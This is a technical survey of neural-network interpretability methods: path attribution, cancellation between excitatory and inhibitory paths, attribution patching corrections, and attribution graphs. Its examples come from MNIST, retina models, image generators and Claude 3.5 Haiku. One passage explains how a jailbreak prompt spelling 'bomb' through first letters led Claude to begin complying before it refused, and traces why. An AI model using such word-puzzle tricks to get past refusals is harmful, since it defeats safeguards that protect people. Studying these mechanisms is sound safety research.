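A strongly active neuron can have no net effect on the output if it raises the output through one path in the network and lowers it by the same amount through another. A score for the whole neuron is then close to zero, as it would be if no later unit used the neuron. Similarly, a boulder that endangers a hiker but also makes the hiker duck leaves the hiker's survival unchanged, because its two effects cancel.

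Active neurons often have little effect on the output. Melander and colleagues measured the contributions of hidden units with their method CODEC (contribution decomposition). In every layer of ResNet-50 they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, so many active channels contributed little to the output. CODEC can't show why, because it gives each unit a single number that sums its contributions along every path to the output. That number may be small because the contributions along all the paths are weak, or because strong contributions with opposite signs cancel.

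Liu and colleagues score each route separately to tell these cases apart, a method they call Complete Path Contribution. Three of them also worked on CODEC.

### Scoring a path

A path is a chain of connected units that starts at one input and ends at the output. Integrated gradients scores an input from the average slope of the output along the line from baseline to input. By the chain rule, that slope is a sum with one term for each path, and each term is the product of the slopes along the path's links. Liu and colleagues keep the terms apart, so that each path has its own score:

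(x − x′) × ∫₀¹ s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L d*t*

Here x and x′ are the actual and baseline values of the input where the path starts. Each s is the slope of one unit with respect to the unit before it, taken a fraction *t* of the way along the line. In a ReLU network, this slope is the connection's weight when the receiving unit is on and zero when it is off. Suppose an input rises from 0 to 1 and its path has weights of 2, −3 and 1. If every unit on the path is on along the whole line, the path's score is −6. If one unit turns on only halfway along, the score is −3.

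The scores of all paths add up to the change in output because they are the individual terms of the integrated gradients scores. They also add up at every level in between. Each path in a simple layered network passes through exactly one neuron in a given layer, so grouping the paths by that neuron counts each path once. Each group's total is the neuron's score, which equals the score CODEC would give. Grouping by connection gives a score for each connection, and grouping by starting point gives back integrated gradients. This property, which Liu and colleagues call hierarchical completeness, is useful because it puts the amounts of excitation and inhibition at different levels in units of the same output.

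The formula for a single path dates from 2020, when researchers introduced it as "influence paths" to study how a recurrent language model matched verbs to their subjects. They later extended it to BERT. They used it to rank paths, while Liu and colleagues use it to measure how much the paths cancel.

### Two inputs and four paths

Their smallest example has two inputs, *a* and *b*, a middle unit *c* = *ab*, and an output *d* = *a* + *b* − *c*. Each input reaches the output directly and also through *c*. With a baseline of zero, the direct path from *a* scores *a*. On the path through *c*, at a fraction *t* of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the slope of *c* with respect to *a* is *tb* and the slope of *d* with respect to *c* is −1. Their product, −*tb*, averages −*b*/2 along the line, and multiplying by *a* gives this path a score of −*ab*/2.

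| Inputs (*a*, *b*) | *a* directly | *a* through *c* | *b* through *c* | *b* directly | Output | Total for *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −½ | −½ | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| (2, 2) | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues describe this network as an approximate exclusive-or. That label fits if an active input has the value 2, because the output is then 2 when one input is active and 0 when both are. If inputs are 0 or 1, the function is an OR, since the output at (1, 1) is 1.

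In the last row, *a* lowers the output directly and raises it by the same amount through *c*, so its total is zero. But setting *a* to 0 while *b* stays at 2 changes the output from 3 to 2, so *a* was adding 1. If *b* were 0, *a* would lower the output from 0 to −1. The total of zero is the average of these two effects, so it doesn't show that the effect of *a* depends on *b*. The two path scores at least show that *a* affects the output in opposite directions along different paths.

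### A neuron that stops counting against a 3

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a small ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images. The network has three hidden layers of 128 neurons each and ten outputs, one logit per digit. It classified over 95% of test images correctly.

They searched its first hidden layer for a neuron that met three conditions, and chose neuron 13. The neuron had to be active on at least 30% of the validation images. Its average contribution to the correct digit's logit, ignoring sign, had to be in the top quarter. Finally, its activation had to predict its contribution poorly.

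Neuron 13 raises the logits of some digits and lowers those of others in a fixed pattern, and these effects grow with its activation. The exception is the logit for 3, which the neuron consistently lowers when the image shows another digit. When the image shows a 3, the neuron may still be active, but its average effect on that logit is close to zero. This presumably helps the network, because the neuron would otherwise lower the logit of the correct digit.

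Neuron 13 connects to the logit for 3 through 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths, one for each pair of a second-layer and a third-layer neuron. On images of a 3, the excitatory and inhibitory paths have nearly equal totals, so they cancel. Each total is about as large as it is in cases where the neuron has a large net effect, such as raising the logit for 9 or lowering the logit for 8. The lack of a net effect is therefore not due to a lack of response downstream.

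The same two explanations apply one layer further on. Some second-layer neurons pass on almost nothing from neuron 13 because their paths through the third layer cancel, and others because all their paths are weak, but each neuron's total looks the same in both cases.

Because neuron 13 was chosen for its unusual behaviour, it can't show how common such cancellation is. It was also active on only 561 of the 1,012 images of a 3 in the validation set.

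### Do path scores predict what interventions do?

Path scores come from slopes, so they may not match the effect of actually changing a path. **Path patching** measures that effect directly by giving one path its values from an altered input, leaving the other paths as they were, and recording the change in output. Researchers used this method to trace GPT-2's name-completion circuit, letting each replacement reach only one target at a time.

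Liu and colleagues took the 100 strongest paths of neuron 13 on images of a 3 and patched each with its values from a black image, which was also their baseline. The effect of patching a path can depend on what else has changed, so they repeated the test in 3,001 contexts. In 3,000 of them, they also set a random selection of the other first-layer neurons to their baseline values. A path's score stayed close to its patching effect, and the gaps were much smaller than many of the differences between contexts.

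They also patched many paths together, for every combination of digit shown and logit measured. Patching all the excitatory paths changed the output by about the total of their scores, and the same was true for the inhibitory paths and for all 16,384 paths at once. So removing the whole of neuron 13 leaves the average logit for 3 almost unchanged, while removing only its excitatory or only its inhibitory paths changes it noticeably. The neuron's near-zero total is therefore not an artefact of averaging over slopes, as it could have been in the two-input example.

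### Gross and net contributions

Liu and colleagues measured how widespread cancellation is by comparing two totals. The **net contribution** is the sum of the parts of a neuron's effect with their signs included, and the **gross contribution** is the sum of their sizes. Parts of +5 and −4 have a net contribution of 1 and a gross contribution of 9, so the ratio of gross to net is 9. If all parts have the same sign, the ratio is 1.

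They calculated the gross and net contributions of all 128 first-layer neurons in 100 scenarios, each pairing an input digit with an output logit. Of the 12,800 neuron-scenario pairs, 12,400 had some contribution to measure. They split each neuron's effect first by its 128 connections to the second layer and then by its 16,384 paths. The net contribution is the same either way, but the ratio of gross to net was roughly three times as large for paths as for connections. Two more networks trained from different random starting weights gave nearly the same distribution. Neurons with the same net contribution also differed widely in gross contribution, so some quiet neurons have weak paths and others have strong paths that cancel.

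Some of this increase is mathematically certain, because splitting a total into smaller parts can raise the gross contribution but never lower it. If a connection's contribution of +1 is the sum of two paths that contribute +3 and −2, counting the paths separately raises the gross contribution from 1 to 5. Only the size of the increase is a finding, and there is little to compare it with. A network with random weights would also have paths of both signs, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how much those would cancel. The result shows that a net score can leave out a lot of activity, but it doesn't show that training produced the cancellation because it serves a function.

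They also found that a small share of the paths accounts for much of the output. The table shows the share of each population needed to reach half of the change in output from the baseline. The last column converts these shares into approximate counts.

| Parts of the network | Share needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in one layer | Close to 10% | 13 of 128 |
| Connections between two hidden layers | About 1% | 160 of 16,384 |
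| Paths from input to output | Less than 0.1% | Up to 1.6 million of 1.6 billion |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the computation is sparser at the level of paths. It does involve a smaller share of the paths than of the neurons, but the number of paths involved is much larger, so a list of neurons gives a much shorter explanation. The longer list of paths is worthwhile when the question is how a particular neuron produces its effect.

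### Finding the strongest paths

Even listing 1.6 billion paths is impractical, and the number grows exponentially with depth. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote a search that finds the strongest paths without examining the rest:

1. Work backwards from the output and record, for each unit, the largest effect that any route from there to the output could have.
2. Start a partial path at each input. Combine its effect so far with the recorded maximum to get a bound, which no path that continues it can exceed.
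3. Extend the partial path with the highest bound by one unit, calculate new bounds for the results, and repeat.
4. When a finished path has a score at least as large as every remaining bound, return it as the strongest path left.

Suppose a finished path scores 5 and the most promising partial path has an upper bound of 4. No continuation of that partial path can beat 5, so the search doesn't need to extend it.

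In a network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons, the search found the strongest 100,000 of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in 11 minutes on a laptop. A simpler approach keeps only the most important connections in each layer and joins them into paths. To find all the strongest paths in the three-layer network this way, Liu and colleagues had to list about 100 times as many paths as they wanted, and about 10,000 times as many when they selected neurons instead of connections. Strong paths often run through neurons that look unimportant, as we should expect if the paths through those neurons cancel.

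The search is not guaranteed to be fast. It is fast only while the bounds stay close to the true scores, and nobody knows whether they do in much deeper networks.

### Cancellation in a model of the retina

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a model of a mouse's retina. The model is a convolutional network trained to predict how 36 ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, fire in response to a film of natural scenes. It has two hidden layers with 16 channels each. If a path is defined by the channel it passes through in each hidden layer, 256 paths lead to each ganglion cell, few enough to plot them all over time.

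The paths cancelled heavily here too. The gross contribution was between 2.7 and 12.8 times the net, depending on the cell, with a median of 6.2. In the cell studied most closely, the strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones and became active just as the excitatory paths peaked. This suggests that inhibition shapes each burst of firing instead of suppressing the cell constantly.

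Many of the paths rose and fell together. For that cell, four groups of paths accounted for 88% of the variance in the path scores, and the median across all 36 cells was 82%. Each group combined excitation and inhibition and responded to a different visual pattern. CODEC had already found groups of channels in similar models and linked them to changes in what a cell responds to. But it analysed each layer separately, so it could not show which first-layer channels acted through which second-layer ones.

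How far these results apply to real retinas depends on how accurate the model is. Its predictions for the main cell correlated with the recorded firing rate at 0.57. The median across cells was 0.42, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings. A second model trained from a different starting point produced nearly the same groups for the main cell, so the results are at least stable.

### Baselines, blind spots and size

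The scores depend on the baseline, as all scores based on integrated gradients do. For neuron 13, Liu and colleagues compared a black baseline image with a grey one, a white one and the average of all the digits. The excitatory and inhibitory totals changed little, and more than 80% of the strongest paths generally stayed the same. The small net contribution changed more in relative terms, as expected for a difference between two large numbers. On a few images, nearly all the paths changed sign because the neuron's activation lay between its values on the two baselines, making it a rise from one baseline and a fall from the other.

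The ReLU causes a more serious problem for path scores, the same one that made integrated gradients miss the veto in the three-input unit. If a unit stays off all along the line, every path through it scores zero, however much excitation and inhibition the unit receives. Path scores can therefore reveal signals that cancel after passing through active units, but not a veto that keeps a unit off throughout.

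The largest network Liu and colleagues tested was ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. In this network, they scored pairs of attention heads in two chosen layers instead of paths through single neurons. For most of the layer pairs they examined, excitation and inhibition along paths through a head in both layers were similar in size and nearly cancelled, leaving a small net effect. The pattern of these contributions could reverse between two images of the same kind of object. The researchers do not claim to know what the patterns mean.

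They have not tested the method on a large language model, and testing it neuron by neuron would be hard because the search requires the slope between every pair of connected units. For GPT-2 small, a single table of slopes between two layers would take up 2.5 terabytes. Calculating slopes only as the search requires them would save memory but take longer, and grouping neurons into larger units loosens the bounds.

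### How fast estimates lose a cancelling neuron

In language models, scoring even single neurons can take too much compute, because exact patching needs one run of the model for every component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token. Attribution patching, introduced by Nanda in *Attribution Patching*, uses slopes to estimate all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass.

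Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that cancellation can make such an estimate badly wrong. Suppose that replacing a neuron's activation lowers the output by 1.0 directly and raises it by 1.1 through later layers, for a true effect of +0.1. Because the later layers are not linear, the slope may underestimate their part by about 9%, giving +1.0. The estimated total is then zero, and the neuron is left off the list.

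To address this cancellation, GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer of the model. Each time, it sets the slope through one layer's output to zero, which removes every route that passes through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

Suppose a model has five layers, the neuron is in the first, and its indirect effect passes only through the fourth. Dropping the first layer removes the neuron's whole effect, so the estimate is 0. Dropping the second, third or fifth leaves both the direct and indirect effects, which still cancel to 0. Dropping the fourth leaves only the direct effect of −1.0. The final score is 1.0 ÷ 4 = 0.25. This is higher than the true effect of 0.1, but it is enough to make the neuron a candidate for exact patching, which then gives the right figure.

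Kramár and colleagues combined GradDrop with a separate correction for attention, called the result AtP*, and tested it on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt named Barcelona and the model had to name the country. GradDrop moved three badly underrated neurons much higher in the ranking. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits well with direct and indirect effects cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

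Even then the benefit was limited, and on attention components most of the improvement came from the other correction. Cancellation affects different neurons on different prompts, so averaging over many prompts already reduces the problem. Kramár and colleagues recommended the full method only for a single pair of prompts.

### What has replaced it

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding circuits, offers a version of GradDrop only among its research methods. Its recommended default is EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of each connection by averaging slopes at points along the path from the altered activations to the original ones.

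Newer work tries to correct the error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of it to how later layers respond to a change, and found that the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function barely predicts it. Their correction adds half the curvature of the whole network's response, which takes one more backward pass. For large changes, they split the replacement into several steps and correct each one. In the cancelling example, this method would aim to recover the missing 0.1, whereas GradDrop only indicates that something may be missing.

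The table shows their error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name completion | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, name completion | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too expensive |
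| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too expensive |

The correction works very well on some tasks and hardly at all on others, and a single step can make the results worse. In GPT-2's name circuit, it moved head 4.11, a previous-token head, from 27th to 12th place, while exact patching ranks it 7th. Zhang and Wang leave AtP* out of this comparison because it works at a different level of detail. They also group it with fixes that use only local curvature. That description fits AtP*'s attention correction better than its GradDrop step, which works on routes through later layers.

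Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt many estimates are wrong in the same direction. They patch a small sample of neurons to measure their effects exactly, shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and use the remaining time to check the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time only for checking. It also did better than the curvature correction and integrated gradients at the settings they tried, and it still helped in a model with 32 billion parameters. But if cancellation makes a neuron's estimate near zero, the method won't check that neuron unless it happens to be in the sample.

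The reliability of the uncorrected estimates varies greatly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them with exact patching in two models that control robots and found correlations of 0.95 and 0.09. The default method, EAP-IG, also has problems. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), its circuits kept 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models tested, while circuits of the same size from ACDC, which patches connections one at a time, kept 79% to 99%. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), which used small models with known circuits, about 75% of EAP-IG's errors were missed connections. Cancellation could cause such misses, as could the substitutable inputs that noising fails to detect.

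However, better estimates would not solve the problem with neuron 13, because all of these methods estimate the net effect of replacing a component or a connection, and on images of a 3 that effect really is close to zero. GradDrop might give the neuron a high score, but the exact patching that follows would show almost no effect, so the neuron would be rejected as a false positive.

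## Known and unknown names in Claude: causes that are features switched off

Neuron 13 was active but had almost no effect on the logit for 3. Conversely, an inactive feature can determine an answer if the model would have answered differently with that feature on. Researchers at Anthropic found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 language model, when they studied how it answers questions about familiar and unfamiliar people.

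### How an attribution graph is built

They used attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. Building one takes four steps:

1. Train a **transcoder**, a network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features and activates only a few at a time. Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
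2. Replace the MLP layers with these features and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong on this prompt, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. Freeze the attention patterns and the divisor that rescales the residual stream.
3. Draw a node for every active feature, and further nodes for the prompt's tokens, the transcoder's errors and the likely output tokens. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight between them.
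4. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This usually removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

Freezing attention makes the direct effects between features linear, so a feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. Positive edges excite the feature and negative edges inhibit it. Transcoder features output zero below a threshold and are never negative, so a negative edge from a feature always reflects a negative weight. Gated neurons are more ambiguous because their activations can be negative, which makes a negative weight excitatory.

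The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token. It still had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The graph assigns what the features miss to error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. Freezing attention also means the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why.

### A refusal that is on by default

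The researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball". When they asked the same question about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The apology comes from the training that turned the model into an assistant. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

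On the Batkin question, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them and started the apology. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a person and the assistant excite the "can't answer" features, so these seem to be on by default. "Unknown name" features excite them further, and also seem to come on by default whenever a name appears.

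On the Jordan question, features for Michael Jordan activated a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibited the "can't answer" features, which were weaker than on the Batkin question or completely off. So the model apologises by default, and recognising a name normally prevents the apology.

The team tested this account by changing the features' activations. The table also includes two requests, one for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, and one for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a better-known AI researcher.

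| Question | Usual response | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Apology | Turn on "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Turn on "unknown name" features | No refusal |
| A paper by Batson | Apology | Turn on "known answer" features | Invents an answer, with a stronger effect at higher activations |
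| A paper by Karpathy | A paper he did not write | Suppress "known answer" features | Eventually refuses |

On the Karpathy question, the mechanism went wrong and Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. The model apparently recognised the name but didn't have the answer. With the apology suppressed, it produced a plausible guess.

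A single unit with made-up weights can reproduce this pattern:

can't answer = ReLU(2 × assistant + unknown name − 4 × known answer)

The "assistant" input is 1 in every conversation.

| Question about | Unknown name | Known answer | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin or Batson | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Jordan | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Karpathy | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

The "known answer" input is weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, but it is still strong enough to keep the unit off. Setting it to zero would raise the unit's activation to 2. The unit may also explain why turning on the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse the Jordan question. An "unknown name" input of 1 raises the pre-activation only from −2 to −1, which leaves the unit off.

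In the real circuit, the team had to make changes much larger than the features' usual activations to get interesting effects, and concluded that it had found only part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues add that they often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value, instead of zero, to suppress it effectively. In the simplified unit, setting "known answer" to −1 would contribute +4, which actively promotes refusal. A refusal after such a change is therefore weaker evidence of a veto than a refusal after setting the feature to zero.

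### Why the graph omits the decisive event

An attribution graph for "Basketball" shows features for Michael Jordan exciting features for basketball, which in turn raise the logit for the word. It doesn't show why Claude answered at all, because a "can't answer" feature that is completely off has no node, so the graph can't include an edge showing what suppressed it.

The edges into each remaining node still add up correctly when inactive features are omitted, because an inactive feature contributes zero times its weight to everything downstream. Integrated gradients had the same problem with the vetoed three-input unit, where the scores satisfied additive completeness but missed the veto.

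Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand if they already suspect it matters. But much of the method's appeal is that it lets them explore without a hypothesis, and there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from. Weights that hold across prompts have a related problem, because filtering them by which features are active together discards pairs in which one feature always switches off the other.

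### Influence scores without signs

A suppressor that is active does appear in the graph before pruning, and its edges keep their signs. However, the scores that decide which nodes survive pruning ignore those signs. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues first replace every edge with its absolute value, or alternatively set the negative edges to zero. They then divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, the influence of every node on every other is

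B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers direct edges, A² covers paths of two edges, and so on.

In a graph with three nodes, a source contributes +5 directly to an output. The source also activates a middle feature, which has no other input and contributes −4 to the output. The output is therefore 1.

| Measure | Source | Middle feature |
|---|---|---|
| Signed effect on the output | +1 | −4 |
| Influence with absolute values | 1 | 0.44 |
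| Influence with negative edges set to zero | 1 | 0 |

With absolute values, the output's incoming edges become 5/9 and 4/9. The source scores 1 in total, with 5/9 from its direct edge and 4/9 from the path through the middle feature. These scores would be the same if the middle feature contributed +4 and the output were 9. Setting negative edges to zero instead gives the middle feature a score of 0, so pruning would remove it, even though the output would rise from 1 to 5 without it.

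The published pruning procedure uses absolute values, which is the better choice for finding suppressors. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the effect of removing the first feature. They also ignored the sign of the measured effect, so this result supports the size of the influence scores but does not test whether the graph correctly separates excitation from inhibition.

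### Contrasting prompts

Ameisen and colleagues propose two ways to find important inactive features. They used the first themselves. They compared pairs of prompts, such as the Jordan and Batkin questions, and looked at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. A "can't answer" feature that is off for Jordan shows up because it is on for Batkin. This method is much like choosing a baseline that contains whatever is missing from the input, and it has the same weakness, because the researcher has to think of the right comparison.

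The Anthropic team also used a comparison to study a prompt that got around Claude's refusals. The prompt asked Claude to put together the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Claude wrote the word and started to comply, then refused at the beginning of the next sentence. The graph did not show why Claude had not refused immediately. When Claude refused a direct request, "making a bomb" features had activated "harmful request" features. With the original prompt, the "making a bomb" features were not yet active on the word Claude had just spelled out. When the researchers turned on one of them there, at ten times its later activation, it activated the "harmful request" features and could make Claude refuse at once.

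In this case, the model appears not to have refused because the features that would have triggered a refusal lacked excitation, rather than because something suppressed it. The model had probably not yet connected the word with the request for instructions. Comparing two prompts can identify a feature that was off, but not whether it was inhibited or never excited. To find out, a researcher has to add up the positive and negative contributions to the feature separately.

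### Features one removal away

The other proposal is to remove active features and look for inactive ones that then turn on. Ameisen and colleagues describe such features as "one ablation away" from being active. In the simplified unit, removing "known answer" on the Jordan question raises the pre-activation from −2 to 2, so this search would find "can't answer" without the Batkin question.

The search would miss a feature with two suppressors if either one could keep it off alone. If "known answer" and "known entity" each contributed −4, the pre-activation would be −6, and removing either one would only raise it to −2. This could well happen in Claude, where several features inhibit the "can't answer" group. Removing features in pairs would solve the problem but require far more tests. With 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has 4,700 features to remove one at a time, but about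 11 million pairs.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes experiments that removed single features from models trained on gene activity in individual cells. The main experiment removed 120 features, one at a time, from a model called Geneformer and measured every feature in the later layers, using data from 200 cells. It found 52,116 effects that were at least moderate in size and consistent across cells. The experiment resembles the proposed search, but it did not single out features that had been inactive before the removal.

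Kendiukhov calls 80.1% of these effects inhibitory, but they would usually be called excitatory. He calculates each effect as the target's activation after the source is removed minus its activation before. If the target's activation falls from 5 to 2 when the source is removed, the effect is −3 and he labels it inhibitory, even though the source was adding 3 to the target.

His interpretation fits the ordinary meanings of excitation and inhibition better than his labels do. He says that most targets lose activation because they depend on the removed feature, and that the remaining 20% gain activation because the feature was suppressing them. The edges he labels excitatory therefore indicate inhibition. They make up 11% to 35% of edges, depending on the model and data, so excitation dominates, despite the "inhibitory dominance" in the paper's subtitle.

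Even that share may overstate how much the features suppress one another. The autoencoders keep only the 32 largest features at each position, so when one drops out, another takes its place. Some activations may therefore rise because of this rule rather than because the model had been suppressing them.

### A dog feature that holds down cats

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) looked for suppressors in FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in four steps, guided by a text prompt. They trained a separate transcoder for each layer they studied and each kind of token, text or image. They used contrasting prompts, among other methods, to choose features to study. They searched about 150 graphs and inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each by hand.

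Each graph explains the pre-activation of one chosen feature instead of the model's final output. It can also explain an inactive feature, because a pre-activation below zero is still a sum of positive and negative contributions that the graph can list. Someone has to choose the feature first, but the graph can then show whether that feature was suppressed or never excited.

In the graph of an image feature for cats, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that responded most strongly to the word "dog" and had many negative outgoing edges. They guessed that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. To test this, they multiplied the activations of various features by negative numbers and generated 36 images for each condition. People then labelled the images without knowing which change had produced them.

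| Prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features × −60 | Cat disappears in 32 of 36 images |
| Dog | Dog-suppressing-cat feature × −60 | No cat in any image |
| Dog | Dog features × −60 | Dog disappears in 29 images, cat appears in 1 |
| Dog | Dog features × −20 and suppressor × −30 | Cat appears in 13 images |

The combination produced far more cats than either change alone, so the suppressor probably contributes to the switch. Mazur and colleagues caution that the last two conditions also differ in how strongly they altered the dog features. A test with the dog features at −20 and the suppressor unchanged would separate the two explanations.

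It is also unclear whether the feature normally keeps a cat out of the picture. Multiplying by −30 turns an inhibitory contribution of −1 into an excitatory one of +30, so the experiment both removes the inhibition and adds strong excitation for a cat. On an ordinary dog prompt, there may be so little excitation for a cat that the inhibition makes no difference, as with the starry sky and the banana detector. Setting the feature to zero would be a better test, preferably on a prompt that makes a cat somewhat likely.

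In their work on colours, the generator often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. In the graph for an image feature that represents red, text features associated with stop signs excite it and features for "white" inhibit it, but the excitation is stronger, so the red feature stays active. Reversing the red feature's effect gave the requested colour in only a minority of images. Reversing the effects of the red feature and three of the text features that excite it gave the requested colour in 26 to 30 of 30 images for each of three prompts.

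Part of that improvement might come simply from changing more features, so Mazur and colleagues used eight prompts to compare several ways of choosing the three additional features. Features from the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% for features that tended to be active together with the red one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tracing the signed connections helped mainly by reducing damage, as the graph's features destroyed the object in 13.8% of images instead of 21.7%.

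### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for suppressors without training a dictionary. Their method, NeuronLLM, looks for neurons that raise or lower a language model's chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. It computes integrated gradients for the probability of the correct option relative to the other three. To reduce the effect of lucky guesses, it presents each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and adds up the scores.

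Li and colleagues used five example questions per task to select the 100 neurons with the highest scores and the 100 with the lowest. They then either silenced neurons, by setting their activations to zero, or doubled the activations, and measured accuracy on new questions. The table shows the average relative change over four tasks, which included judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning.

| Model | Silence supportive neurons | Double inhibitory neurons | Double supportive neurons | Silence inhibitory neurons |
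|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −42.1% | −44.6% | +14.3% | +10.8% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −46.0% | −28.9% | +19.3% | +19.3% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −22.8% | −26.0% | +7.9% | +3.7% |

The last column is the most direct evidence of inhibition, because silencing the inhibitory neurons improved the answers. Changing randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect on average. But silencing the inhibitory neurons made LLaMA 2 7B worse at one of the four tasks, dividing sentences into phrases, and the average counts this failure as zero.

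Li and colleagues also report that changing both groups of neurons together works better than changing either alone, and take this as support for their idea that performance depends on the two groups acting against each other. But the comparison favours the combination, because they tried mixtures from all supportive to all inhibitory neurons in steps of 10% and reported the best one. Those mixtures include each group by itself, so the best result could hardly have been worse than either group alone.

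A neuron's role also depended on the task. Li and colleagues found that adjusting neurons to improve commonsense reasoning could harm sentiment classification, and vice versa. Within a task, their method discards any neuron that ranks among the most supportive on one example and the most inhibitory on another. This leaves better targets for steering but excludes the neurons whose effect depends most on context. The method also multiplies each score by the neuron's activation, so a neuron that others have switched off scores zero, just as a silenced "can't answer" feature contributes nothing to the graph for "Basketball".

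## Adding two numbers: weights that matter in some contexts and are cancelled in others

The weights leading into a "can't answer" feature are the same whether it is on or off, so reading them might reveal everything that can suppress it on any prompt, including inputs that an attribution graph leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues tried reading weights this way and got clear results for features that add two numbers. Most weights elsewhere in the model were hard to interpret, and the correction they devised can hide the strongest inhibition along with the meaningless weights.

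### Local edges and global weights

An edge in an attribution graph is a local attribution, which holds for one prompt:

edge from *s* to *t* = *a*ₛ × *w*

Here *a*ₛ is the activation of the source feature *s* on that prompt, and *w* is the strength of its direct connection to the target feature *t*. Part of *w* comes from the direct path along the residual stream and is the same on every prompt. The rest comes from paths through attention heads and changes with where those heads attend.

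The fixed part is a global weight, also called a **virtual weight** because the model doesn't store it as a single number. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers before a later feature reads the result, so the virtual weight is

V = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) · *e*

Each *d* is the list of numbers that *s* writes to the residual stream at one layer, and there is one *d* for each layer from that of *s* to the one before *t*. The list *e* holds the weights *t* uses to read the stream. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

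Suppose *s* writes (1, 0.5) at its own layer and (1, 0) at the next, and *t* reads with (2, −1). The two writes sum to (2, 0.5), so the virtual weight is (2, 0.5) · (2, −1) = 3.5. If the activation of *s* is 0.4, it adds 1.4 to the pre-activation of *t* through this weight. If *s* is off, it adds nothing, but the virtual weight is still 3.5.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found that its features work on the sum along parallel paths. One path finds the last digit, while others estimate the size of the sum with varying precision. On the first path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 excite a lookup feature for that combination, which then excites features for sums ending in 5. Other features place the sum near 92, and together these favour 95.

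A lookup feature is a logical AND, and the model can't do without this step. Suppose a single feature tried to detect sums ending in 5 directly from the two last digits. Its pre-activation *z* would be one contribution from the first digit plus one from the second, plus a bias, so

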